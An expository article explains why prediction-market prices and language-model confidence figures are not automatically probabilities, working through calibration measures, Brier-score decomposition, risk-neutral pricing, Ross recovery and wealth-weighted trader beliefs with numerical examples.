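# When market prices and model outputs should not be read as probabilities

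## What it takes for a number to be a probability

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an event is. Prediction markets and language models both produce numbers that look like probabilities. On a prediction market, people trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract on rain in Chicago tomorrow might trade at 70 cents. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, might say it is "70% sure" of the same rain. Either number can be read as a 70% chance of rain only if it is somebody's degree of belief in the rain, a forecast that matches how often such rain comes, or one of a set of numbers that fit together under the rules of probability. A number can have one of these properties without the others, although people usually assume that they come together.

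### Where the 70 cents comes from

Neither the US commodities statute nor the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) define "event contract". The CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that the agency has used the term since at least 2008 for derivatives on the outcome of an event, often with an all-or-nothing payoff.

Traders set the price through an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. *The Orderbook*, a help page from the large US exchange Kalshi, gives an example in which the highest bid for Yes is 71 cents and the lowest ask is 74 cents. The highest bid for No is therefore 26 cents and the lowest ask is 29 cents, because an offer to buy Yes at a price X is the same as an offer to sell No at $1 − X, as Kalshi's *Getting Orderbook Data* explains.

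So "the price" can mean any of several numbers. Polymarket, another large exchange, displays the midpoint between bid and ask, or the last traded price if the gap is wider than 10 cents. In Kalshi's example, that rule gives 72.5 cents, a price at which nobody in the book is offering to trade.

Two traders can produce a market price that neither of them believes is the probability. Suppose one thinks rain is 80% likely and orders Yes at 70 cents, while the other thinks it is 60% likely and orders No at 30 cents. Each expects to gain 10 cents. The orders match, the combined dollar turns into one Yes contract and one No contract, and the screen shows a Yes price of 70 cents. Polymarket's documentation describes the price as the market's belief, under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities."

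### Where the model's 70% comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula named softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, the top token's probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2.

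A language model's softmax outputs are probabilities of which token it will emit next at a given temperature. Softmax ensures that they add up to 1, but that does not make them probabilities of an event such as rain. When a model writes "70% sure", the "70" is a token or two produced by this process. The token probability is how likely the model was to write those characters, while the stated confidence is the level they express. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) add behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer as a further signal of confidence, and they insist that anyone testing a model should state which signal they are testing.

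### Belief, calibration and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as "it will rain in Chicago tomorrow". Whether language models have credences is an open question. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that it is plausible that they do, but that the evidence is inconclusive. It adds that even if models have credences, the experiments used to measure them may not do so accurately.

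Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic problem in *Are language models rational?*, which is that a model's probabilities attach to tokens, and a token is not a proposition. They propose asking the model whether the proposition holds, then dividing the probability of an assenting answer by the combined probability of assent and dissent. If "yes" gets 0.56, "no" gets 0.24 and evasive answers get the remaining 0.20, the credence is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. This only defines credence, and a model could have a credence of 0.70 in this sense without being right 70% of the time.

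Forecasts are calibrated if events forecast at p happen a share p of the time. In Dawid's example from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 30% of all the events to which a forecaster assigns 30% should occur in the long run.

Numbers on related questions are coherent if they fit together according to the rules of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive outcomes happens is the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti defined coherence through betting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts. On his definition, a person's degrees of belief are incoherent if someone could put together a set of bets at those odds, called a Dutch book, that would lose the person money whatever happens. A theorem shows that numbers that break the rules always allow a Dutch book and that,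 with some care over which bets count, numbers that follow them never do. A person with incoherent beliefs can still avoid the loss by declining to bet.

A town where it rains on exactly half of all days is enough to pull belief, calibration and coherence apart.

- Every morning Ann sincerely thinks that rain is 90% likely and that a dry day is 60% likely. These are her beliefs, and they have nothing else going for them. Buying a contract on each at her own odds costs $1.50 and pays back $1.00 in any weather, and each event in fact happens half the time.
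- A card at the weather station reads "rain 80%" when the barometer is low and "rain 20%" when it is high, and over the years it has rained on just those shares of the days. A second card reads "dry 50%" every day, which is also right in the long run. Both cards are calibrated, and cards have no beliefs. Yet on a low-barometer day the two figures add up to 130%.
- A spreadsheet lists 1% for rain and 99% for dry every day, because somebody once typed a placeholder. The pair is coherent, nobody believes it, and it is badly wrong.

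Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in, expects to be well calibrated. Any such forecaster has this expectation, regardless of how the forecasts turn out. Dawid considered the result destructive for the theory of coherence.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single dry day after a rain contract trades at 70 cents can't show whether the price was calibrated. The result also depends on which forecasts are grouped together. Suppose half of all the 70% forecasts concern elections, where the events happen 80% of the time, and half concern football, where they happen 60% of the time. The combined forecasts are perfectly calibrated at 70%, even though 70% is too low for the election events and too high for the football events.

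Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency against the forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the forecasts were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. Because forecasts seldom repeat exactly, analysts normally sort them into bins (60% to 70%, say), but the choice of bins can change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different diagrams.

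The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number and has the same sensitivity to bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed frequency − average forecast|

A worse defect of expected calibration error (ECE) is that a forecaster can reduce it to zero by quoting the overall average every time. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecast of 50% every morning has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

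The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really think. Someone who believes 70% and reports p expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The expected penalty is therefore 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.22 for 80%, and 0.30 for 100%. The absolute error |p − y| is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so does better by exaggerating.

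The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that counting how often the forecast fell on the wrong side of 50% is proper only in a weak sense. Reporting one's true probability is never a worse strategy under this score, but forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same.

### Ten forecasts worked by hand

In a ten-day example, the forecast chance of rain is 70% on five days and 30% on the other five. It rains on four of the 70% days and one of the 30% days.

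A 70% day with rain has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, and one without rain has 0.7² = 0.49. Four of the five 70% days had rain, so their errors add up to 4 × 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.85. One of the five 30% days had rain, so their errors also add up to 0.85. The Brier score is 1.70 / 10 = 0.17. The observed frequencies of 80% and 20% each differ from the forecast by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10.

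In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, split the Brier score into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) contains a short derivation. In a group of forecasts at p where the event happens a share q of the time, the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². That rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is the calibration gap. The term q(1 − q) is the scatter that would remain even with the right number, and averaged over all groups it equals the variance of the outcomes minus the spread of the q's around the overall rate. Hence:

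Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², and a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance of q from the overall rate, so it is high when the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. Uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus that rate, and the forecaster cannot affect it. The ten forecasts have a reliability of 0.01, a resolution of 0.09 and an uncertainty of 0.25, and 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 gives 0.17 again.

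| Forecasts for the same ten days | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who always says 50% has a better expected calibration error (ECE) than the original forecaster but a much worse Brier score. Resin (2026) warns in *Calibration in Context* against judging forecasts by calibration error alone, because an adjustment can improve calibration while destroying the forecast's ability to tell cases apart. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful when its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which is equivalent to getting a better Brier score than a constant forecast of the overall rate.

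Ten forecasts are far too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. If the chance of rain on the five 70% days was in fact 70%, at least four of them would still be wet 53% of the time. Murphy's split also requires forecasts that take only a few distinct values. Continuous forecasts have to be grouped into bins, and the split is then no longer exact.

### Log odds, slope and intercept

In the ten-day example, the forecasts were too close to 50% in both directions, with 70% where 80% was right and 30% where 20% was right. Multiplying their log odds by a single constant corrects both errors. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, 30% has −0.85, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. The scale stretches the extremes, so the step from 90% to 99% is longer than the step from 50% to 90%.

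Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measures calibration with a straight line on this scale:

log odds of the true frequency = a + b × log odds of the quoted number

The constant a is the recalibration intercept and b is the recalibration slope. Analysts estimate both from past quotes and outcomes, and perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. (The letters are not standard. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, writes the same line with a and b exchanged.)

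Take a quote of 0.70, with log odds of 0.847. If the slope is 1.5 and the intercept 0, the true log odds are 1.5 × 0.847 = 1.271, which corresponds to a frequency of 0.78. If instead the slope is 1 and the intercept 0.4, the true log odds are 0.847 + 0.4 = 1.247, and that is also 0.78 after rounding. Nobody could tell the two errors apart by looking only at things quoted at 70%. Other quotes separate them at once:

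| Quoted number | True frequency, slope 1.5 | True frequency, slope 0.5 | True frequency, intercept 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 40% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 78% | 60% | 78% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% | 93% |

With the intercept near 0, a slope above 1 means that the quoted numbers are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. An intercept shifts all the numbers in the same direction, so an intercept of 0.4 means that events happen more often than quoted all along the scale. The ten forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.64, which is the log odds of 80% divided by the log odds of 70%.

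Some errors can be seen in the quotes before any event has happened. If Yes trades at 66.5 cents and No at 28.5, the implied probabilities add up to 0.95 instead of 1. An intercept error can't be detected this way, because it moves Yes and No in opposite directions and leaves their total at 1.

Risk premiums, locked-up money, fees, bettors' tastes, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the way models word their confidence each affect the slope, intercept or level differently. Different causes can still produce similar effects. The slope is above 1 when cautious forecasters shade every number toward 50%, and also when bettors overpay for outsiders, so the cause can't be identified from the slope alone.

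## Risk-neutral pricing: prices that weight outcomes by the value of money

A price can differ from the probability of an event even if every trader knows that probability, because a dollar is worth more in some outcomes than in others. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though the premium exceeds the average payout per policy, because they would need the money more after a fire. An event contract that pays in bad times also works as insurance, so traders may pay extra for it.

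### A contract on a recession

Suppose next year has a 0.20 probability of a recession and a 0.80 probability of normal times. People earn less in a recession, so an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them then as in normal times. Weighting each probability by the value of a dollar gives 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30 for a contract that pays $1 in a recession and 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 for one that pays $1 in normal times. Anyone who holds both contracts is sure to receive $1, so if interest is zero, the two prices must add up to $1. Dividing each value by the total of 1.10 gives a price of 27.3 cents for the recession contract and 72.7 cents for the other.

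Economists call the 27.3% the risk-neutral probability of a recession. A trader to whom a dollar was worth the same in every outcome would have to believe in a 27.3% chance to find the price fair. For any number of outcomes, the formula is:

risk-neutral probability of outcome i = pᵢmᵢ ÷ sum over all outcomes j of pⱼmⱼ

Here pᵢ is the real probability of outcome i and mᵢ is the value of a dollar in it. The m's make up the pricing kernel, also called the stochastic discount factor. (Training on rewards reweights a language model's outputs by a formula of the same shape.)

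Chen and Kay (2026), in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, derive risk-neutral probabilities from prices. For each state of the world, they take the price of a claim that pays $1 only in that state and multiply it by the riskless return, which removes interest. The results are positive and add up to 1, so they are coherent as probabilities whether or not they match how often each state occurs.

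With two outcomes, dividing the formula for a recession by the formula for normal times cancels the sum. If q is the risk-neutral probability of a recession:

q / (1 − q) = 1.5 × p / (1 − p)

On the log odds scale, multiplying the odds by 1.5 adds log 1.5, or 0.405, whatever the value of p. For example, the log odds of 0.20 are −1.386, and adding 0.405 gives −0.981, the log odds of 0.273. The recalibration line, which runs from the quoted number to the true frequency, therefore has a slope of 1. Its intercept is −0.405 for a contract that pays in the bad outcome and +0.405 for one that pays in the good outcome.

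| Real probability of the event | Price if the event is the bad outcome | Price if the event is the good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 20% | 27.3 cents | 14.3 cents |
| 50% | 60.0 cents | 40.0 cents |
| 80% | 85.7 cents | 72.7 cents |
| 95% | 96.6 cents | 92.7 cents |

Mixing good and bad events can hide the effect, as mixing elections and football did for the 70% forecasts. Among contracts quoted at 70 cents, those on bad outcomes would pay out 61% of the time and those on good outcomes 78%. With equal numbers of each, the average would be close to 70%.

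Whether 1.5 is a reasonable figure depends on how much poorer people are in the bad outcome and how much they mind. Under a common assumption called power utility, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures risk aversion. For a dollar to be worth 1.5 times as much in the recession, consumption would have to be 18% lower if γ = 2, or 8% lower if γ = 5. QuantEcon's *Misspecified recovery*, an online economics lecture, gives a three-state example with γ = 5 and a recession in which consumption is only 0.3% below normal. A dollar is then worth 1.5% more in the recession, rather than 50% more, and a contract paying $1 in a recession with a 20% probability would trade at 20.2 cents.

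### Reading a distribution from option prices

Traders can build event contracts out of ordinary stock-index options. A call option with a strike of 100 pays the amount by which the index ends above 100, and nothing if it ends below. Suppose calls with strikes of 100 and 101 cost $5.00 and $4.55. Buying the 100 call and selling the 101 call costs 45 cents. The pair pays $1 if the index ends at 101 or higher, nothing if it ends at 100 or lower, and part of a dollar in between. Ignoring interest, the risk-neutral probability that the index ends above this range is about 45%.

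The same trade one strike higher costs 42 cents. Buying the first pair and selling the second costs 3 cents and pays the full dollar only if the index ends at 101, so about 3% of the risk-neutral probability lies near 101. Repeating this at every strike produces the whole distribution. The negative of the slope of the call price against the strike gives the probability of ending above the strike, and the curvature gives the density. Breeden and Litzenberger published this result in 1978.

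Kalshi's economic contracts don't need the first step, because they already pay $1 if a figure exceeds a strike. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, gives an example for the Fed's interest rate in December 2025. The contract for a rate above 4.00% last traded at 40 cents and the one for a rate above 4.25% at 22 cents, which leaves 18% for the range between. The paper describes this 18% as a risk-neutral probability that risk premiums may distort.

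Even a correct risk-neutral probability of a loss can leave out much of what investors fear, because it doesn't measure the size of the loss. Walker (2026), in *Beneath the VIX*, used S&P 500 options from January 1990 to July 2026 to price 30 days of protection against the index ending below its forward price, the price that traders can lock in today for that date. The risk-neutral probability of this averaged 42.3% in expansions and 44.4% in recessions. Protection cost considerably more in recessions, but 91.5% of the difference (in logs) came from larger losses rather than a higher probability of loss. An event contract paying $1 if the index ended below its forward price would have cost only about two cents more in recessions.

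The same arithmetic applies to corporate bonds, which yield more than government bonds because they may default. Dividing the extra yield by the share of their money that lenders lose in a default gives a rough risk-neutral default probability per year. For example, an extra yield of 1.2% and a loss of 60% imply a probability of 2%. Sellers of credit-default swaps, which insure bonds against default, charge a yearly rate that converts in the same way.

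Probabilities computed like this typically exceed the historical default rates of similar companies, partly because defaults cluster in recessions. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of defaulting in a recession year and a 0.4% chance in a normal one. With a 20% chance of recession, its real default probability is 0.72%. Using the risk-neutral 27.3% instead of 20% gives an implied probability of 0.84%. Even if companies defaulted only in recessions, the implied probability could be at most 27.3 / 20 = 1.36 times the real one. A larger gap means that a dollar is worth more than 1.5 times as much when companies default, or that the extra yield covers something else, such as the difficulty of selling the bond.

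### Risk aversion or mistaken beliefs

Traders who see a 20% chance of recession and value a recession dollar at 1.5 normal dollars will pay 27.3 cents for the contract. Traders will pay the same price if they see a 27.3% chance and value all dollars equally, or if they see a 33.3% chance and value a recession dollar at 0.75 normal dollars.

Observing more prices does not necessarily reveal whether an investor is risk-averse or has mistaken beliefs. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* shows this for a model of bonds of every maturity. All the bond prices depend on one quantity, which can represent the investor's risk aversion, an error in the investor's beliefs, or a mixture of the two. A model with a risk-neutral investor whose beliefs are suitably wrong therefore fits the data exactly as well as one with a risk-averse investor whose beliefs are correct.

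If recessions priced at 27.3% happen 20% of the time, the price is too high as a forecast, and subtracting 0.405 from its log-odds corrects it whether traders overestimated the risk or knowingly paid extra for insurance. The correction is less likely to keep working if they overestimated the risk, because they can learn from their losses, whereas traders who knowingly bought insurance have no mistake to correct.

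Surveys can also help distinguish between the explanations. QuantEcon's lecture describes work by Piazzesi and colleagues, who used professional forecasters' answers as a measure of beliefs. They attributed part of the apparent risk adjustment in bond prices to those beliefs and so estimated a smaller price of risk. The method assumes that investors believe what the forecasters say.

### Attempts to recover the real probability

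Anyone who knows the pricing kernel can recover the real probabilities by dividing the risk-neutral ones by it and rescaling. The simplest approach is to assume a kernel. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) sets risk aversion at 2, and so multiplies each risk-neutral probability by the square of the market's payoff in that state. Suppose options imply a 10% chance that the market falls by 20% and a 90% chance that it rises by about 2%. The weights are 0.10 × 0.80² = 0.064 and 0.90 × 1.02² = 0.936, so the real probability of the crash is about 6.4%.

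That calculation needs the full risk-neutral distribution, but exchanges list options at only a limited number of strikes. *The Physical Crash Frontier* finds that, under certain conditions, such quotes are consistent with a real crash probability arbitrarily close to zero if risk aversion is above 1. A tiny probability of an enormous rally hardly changes any option price, but the calculation raises the payoff to a power, which can give that rally a large weight and leave little for the crash.

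A second approach estimates the kernel from history by comparing past option-implied distributions with the returns that followed. Jensen, Lando and Pedersen (2019) list many such studies from the 1990s onward. The approach needs many comparable cases, which exist for a stock index but not for a particular war.

Stephen Ross's 2015 theorem uses the prices of moving from every state to every other state, and requires neither an assumed level of risk aversion nor historical data. *Positive Eigenfunctions of Markovian Pricing Operators* (2014) sets out its conditions. The economy must have no frictions or arbitrage opportunities and a finite number of states, each reachable from the others. The chance of moving to a state must depend only on the current state. The kernel must also be "transition independent", which means it equals a constant discount factor δ times the value of a dollar in the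 new state, divided by its value in the old one.

To see how the theorem works, suppose that normal times lead to a recession with probability 0.20 and that a recession leads to another with probability 0.60. A recession dollar is again worth 1.5 normal dollars, and δ is 1. The prices are then:

| Current state | $1 if recession comes next | $1 if normal times come next | $1 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
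| Normal | $0.300 | $0.800 | $1.100 |
| Recession | $0.600 | $0.267 | $0.867 |

An analyst who sees only these prices looks for a positive number z for each state, such that multiplying each price in a row by the z of the state it leads to and adding the results gives δ times the z of the current state. The solution is z = 2/3 for recession, z = 1 for normal times and δ = 1. The normal row gives 0.300 × 2/3 + 0.800 × 1 = 1, and the recession row gives 0.600 × 2/3 + 0.267 × 1 = 0.667. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the only other positive solutions are multiples of these z's. Each z is the inverse of the value of a dollar in that state, so a recession dollar is worth 1.5 normal dollars. Dividing the price of $0.300 by 1.5 gives the real probability of 0.20.

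The last column contains the information about risk aversion. A guaranteed dollar costs $1.10 in normal times and $0.87 in a recession, so the interest rates are −9% and 15%. If it cost the same in both states, equal z's would solve the equations, and the theorem would return the risk-neutral probabilities as if they were the real ones. Mu (2022), in *The Ross Recovery Theorem and The Term Structure of Interest Rates*, obtains the corresponding result for a flat term structure, where the interest rate is the same at every maturity. In a market example with actual interest rates, the recovered distribution was still close to the risk-neutral one.

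In 2016, Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman objected to Ross's restriction on the kernel. QuantEcon explains that a kernel in this setting generally has a third factor, h, besides the discount factor and the ratio of dollar values. This factor averages 1 over the possible next states but can differ between them. Ross's theorem assumes that h is 1 everywhere. If it isn't, the calculation gives h × p instead of p, and the error can't be detected from the prices.

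In QuantEcon's three-state example, consumption always returns to its trend, h is 1, and the method recovers the true probabilities exactly. But when shocks are permanent, two recessions leave people poorer than one, so the value of a dollar depends on the path the economy has taken, not just its current state. In the lecture's examples with such long-run risks, the recovered probabilities of bad states are too high because they still include part of the risk premium.

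In *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, Jackwerth and Menner (2020) tested the theorem on S&P 500 options from April 1986 to December 2017. If a forecast distribution is right, actual returns should land in each tenth of it a tenth of the time. Four statistical tests strongly rejected the recovered distributions. The distributions' means and variances also failed to predict later returns and volatility.

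Part of the difficulty is that markets price only moves from the current state. With the index at 1,000, options give the price of a fall to 900, but not the price that a recovery to 1,000 would have if the index were already at 900. Jackwerth and Menner had to infer the missing prices from options with different maturities, which determine them poorly. Their basic version produced extreme interest rates in some states. When they limited those rates and smoothed the prices, the kernel was almost flat, so the method made almost no adjustment for risk. This is consistent with the two-state example, since the adjustment depends on differences in interest rates.

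Jackwerth and Menner could not reject two much simpler methods, one assuming power utility and the other using the distribution of returns over the previous five years. Jensen and colleagues had meanwhile relaxed one of Ross's conditions, that the prices of moves stay the same over time. Each additional maturity adds one more equation than unknown probabilities, so enough maturities can determine the kernel. Their version still rules out the third factor, and Jackwerth and Menner report that a statistical test rejected this version too.

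### When the premium matters for event contracts

If the interest rate is zero and the kernel is scaled to average 1, the price of an event contract is the real probability plus the covariance between the event and the kernel. In the recession example, the scaled kernel is 1.5 / 1.1 = 1.364 in a recession, so the covariance is 0.20 × 0.364 = 0.073. Adding that to 0.20 gives the price of 27.3 cents. The covariance is zero if the event is unrelated to how much people need money. This is true of most news about a single company, and of a ball game except for the few people whose income depends on it.

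Prices can be well above the real probabilities for recessions, wars and natural disasters, because money is worth more after them. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and a dollar would be worth three times as much after it, a contract that pays $1 if it happens would trade at 5.8 cents, nearly three times the real probability. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money when a disaster occurs, have an established market. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) prices one for German windstorms by deliberately setting the probabilities of partial and total loss higher than in its simulations. The size of the increase is a modelling choice, so it does not measure what investors in event contracts demand.

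Traders' needs affect the prices of event contracts more than those of stock options. A bank that sells an option can offset much of its risk by trading the stock, which ties the option's price to the stock's. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that a dealer in event contracts has no underlying asset to trade for this purpose before the event is settled. The contracts' prices can therefore reflect the fears and beliefs of a small group of traders.

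Markets with different traders can price the same interest-rate decision differently. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's prices with those of options on SOFR, a short-term interest rate, for the last quarter of 2025. Option prices gave the most weight to no rate cut, while Kalshi's prices gave more to a quarter-point cut. Institutions that own many bonds lose money when rates stay high, so they may have paid extra for options that pay in that case. Survey results were closer to the prices on Kalshi, which attracts small investors. However, SOFR was about 0.06 percentage points above the Fed's target rate, which explains some of the gap without any risk premium.

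Diercks and colleagues also tested Kalshi's distributions against economic releases since 2022, using the same logic that Jackwerth and Menner applied to stock returns. For unemployment and headline inflation, the p-values were between 0.03 and 0.06, so deviations this large would be unusual if the distributions were right. Low unemployment and low inflation happened slightly more often than the prices implied. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, and for the Fed's interest rate, the p-values ranged from 0.20 to 0.62, so the test found no sign of a problem.

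A risk premium would cause unemployment and inflation to be overpriced, and Diercks and colleagues read the overpricing as some evidence of one. The evidence is thin. It covers only a few years of monthly releases, and inflation was falling from a peak in that period, so traders who were slow to expect the decline would also have overpriced inflation. A general fear of inflation should also have caused core inflation to be overpriced.

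The gaps were larger for extreme outcomes. During 2025, Kalshi's prices gave much more weight than surveys did to inflation above 4% and to a shrinking economy. Traders may have been paying extra for insurance against stagflation, and small investors may have held different opinions from professionals. These contracts also trade infrequently, and *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists stale quotes, fees and limited depth among the things other than probability that a Kalshi price can reflect.

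A cleaner test compares two prices for the same payoff. Any risk premium depends on the payoff, so it should affect both prices equally and cancel out of the difference. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (Portnaya, 2026) compares three Polymarket contracts from 2023 with options on the exchange Binance. Each contract was on whether Bitcoin would end above a threshold. In the largest sample, 214 hourly observations of a contract on a price above $27,000, Polymarket's Yes price averaged 40.4 cents and the value implied by the options averaged 34.8 cents. Across all three contracts, the gap averaged 6.3 percentage points. It was widest when the options implied a low probability, which Portnaya attributes to speculative demand for long shots.

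Three contracts on one asset in two months are weak evidence for a general claim, and for one of them Polymarket's price was below the options-implied price in most hours. A parallel test on Ethereum found an average gap of only 1.3 points, and the sign varied between contracts. Still, trading costs alone can't easily explain a gap as large as Bitcoin's, and a risk premium that both markets share can't explain it at all.

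Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, estimated a single distortion for 290,730 settled contracts and questions on six platforms. The formula, borrowed from the pricing of catastrophe bonds, is:

price = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and λ is the size of the distortion. Yang's pooled estimate of λ is 0.183, which turns a 10% chance into a price of about 13.5 cents. On the log odds scale, this distortion adds 0.29 to a probability of 50% and 0.35 to a probability of 10%, so it mostly shifts the intercept.

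Yang treats λ as a way to separate risk premiums from probabilities, but a risk premium explains several of the results poorly. The estimate of λ is also positive, and larger, on three platforms where forecasters stake their reputation but no money: 0.29 on Metaculus, 0.57 on Good Judgment and 0.64 on INFER. On Manifold, where people trade play money, it is −0.22. In the markets with the most trading, it is close to zero. Yang cautions that the platforms differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of real money.

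A risk premium should also raise Yes prices for bad events and lower them for good ones, but λ raises both. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, suggests a simpler cause, that traders systematically overbet Yes in markets that mostly settle No. If that is the main source of λ, Yes prices on ball games need the same correction as Yes prices on recessions, whereas a correction for risk would not change the ball game prices.

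## Limited budgets and money locked until settlement

A price can differ from what traders believe even if they attach no extra value to money in bad times. Traders disagree, and the price depends on how much money each of them bets. That money is also locked up until settlement, sometimes for a year or more, while it could be earning interest elsewhere.

### Whose belief the price reflects

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers a market in which every trader has a fixed budget and cares only about expected profit. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies spends the whole budget on Yes, and everyone else spends it on No. At a price of p, a dollar buys 1/p Yes contracts or 1/(1 − p) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the market clears when:

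money on Yes ÷ p = money on No ÷ (1 − p)

The share of the money on Yes therefore equals p. At a price of 70 cents, traders who put the probability above 70% hold 70% of the money, and those who put it below 70% hold the other 30%.

Many average beliefs are consistent with this. The average is lowest if the Yes buyers all believe barely more than 70% and the No buyers think the event is impossible, which gives 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.49. It is highest if the Yes buyers are certain and the No buyers believe barely less than 70%, which gives 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.91. At a price of p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At 50 cents the range is 25% to 75%, and at 5 cents it is 0.25% to 9.75%. Manski therefore considers prices near 0 or 1 much more informative than prices in the middle. The range is still wide in relative terms, since at 5 cents the average belief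 could be a twentieth of the price or nearly double it.

Reaching the bounds requires two sharply opposed camps, but the price can differ from the average belief without them. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, with an average of 80%. The price is then 71.4 cents, because 71.4% of the money belongs to people who put the probability above 71.4%. Mukhtar Ali derived the same condition for racetrack bets in 1977 and suggested it as a reason bettors appear to overpay for outsiders.

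Traders might also learn from the price. Manski shows that the price stays the same if they move their beliefs only part of the way toward it. Someone who starts at 90%, sees a price of 70 cents and moves to 80% still bets their whole budget on Yes.

Few people would stake everything they have on a small edge, however. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, let traders choose how much to bet and assume they have log utility, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys this many Yes contracts (a negative number means No contracts):

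y × (q − p) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Each trader's purchases are proportional to their wealth, y, and to the gap between their belief, q, and the price, p. Purchases and sales balance when p equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is the sum of y × q across all traders divided by the sum of y. Steven Gjerstad independently obtained the same result in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*.

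For example, suppose a pessimist with $900 believes 60% and an optimist with $100 believes 90%. With log utility, the price is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 63 cents. The optimist spends $73 on 116 Yes contracts, and the pessimist spends $43 on 116 No contracts. The simple average of their beliefs is 75%, but the pessimist has nine times as much money. Dividing the same $1,000 differently changes the price:

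| Pessimist's money (believes 60%) | Optimist's money (believes 90%) | Price with log utility | Price if traders stake everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $100 | 63 cents | 60 cents |
| $500 | $500 | 75 cents | 60 cents |
| $300 | $700 | 81 cents | 70 cents |
| $100 | $900 | 87 cents | 90 cents |

The last column follows Manski's rule. In the third row, $700 buys 1,000 Yes contracts at 70 cents and $300 buys 1,000 No contracts at 30 cents. In the second row, the optimist's $500 buys 833 Yes contracts at 60 cents. The pessimist expects to break even at that price and has more than enough money to take the other side.

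Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that weighting traders' beliefs by wealth can improve a forecast if accurate traders grow rich over time. The weights help less if people bring in money they made some other way.

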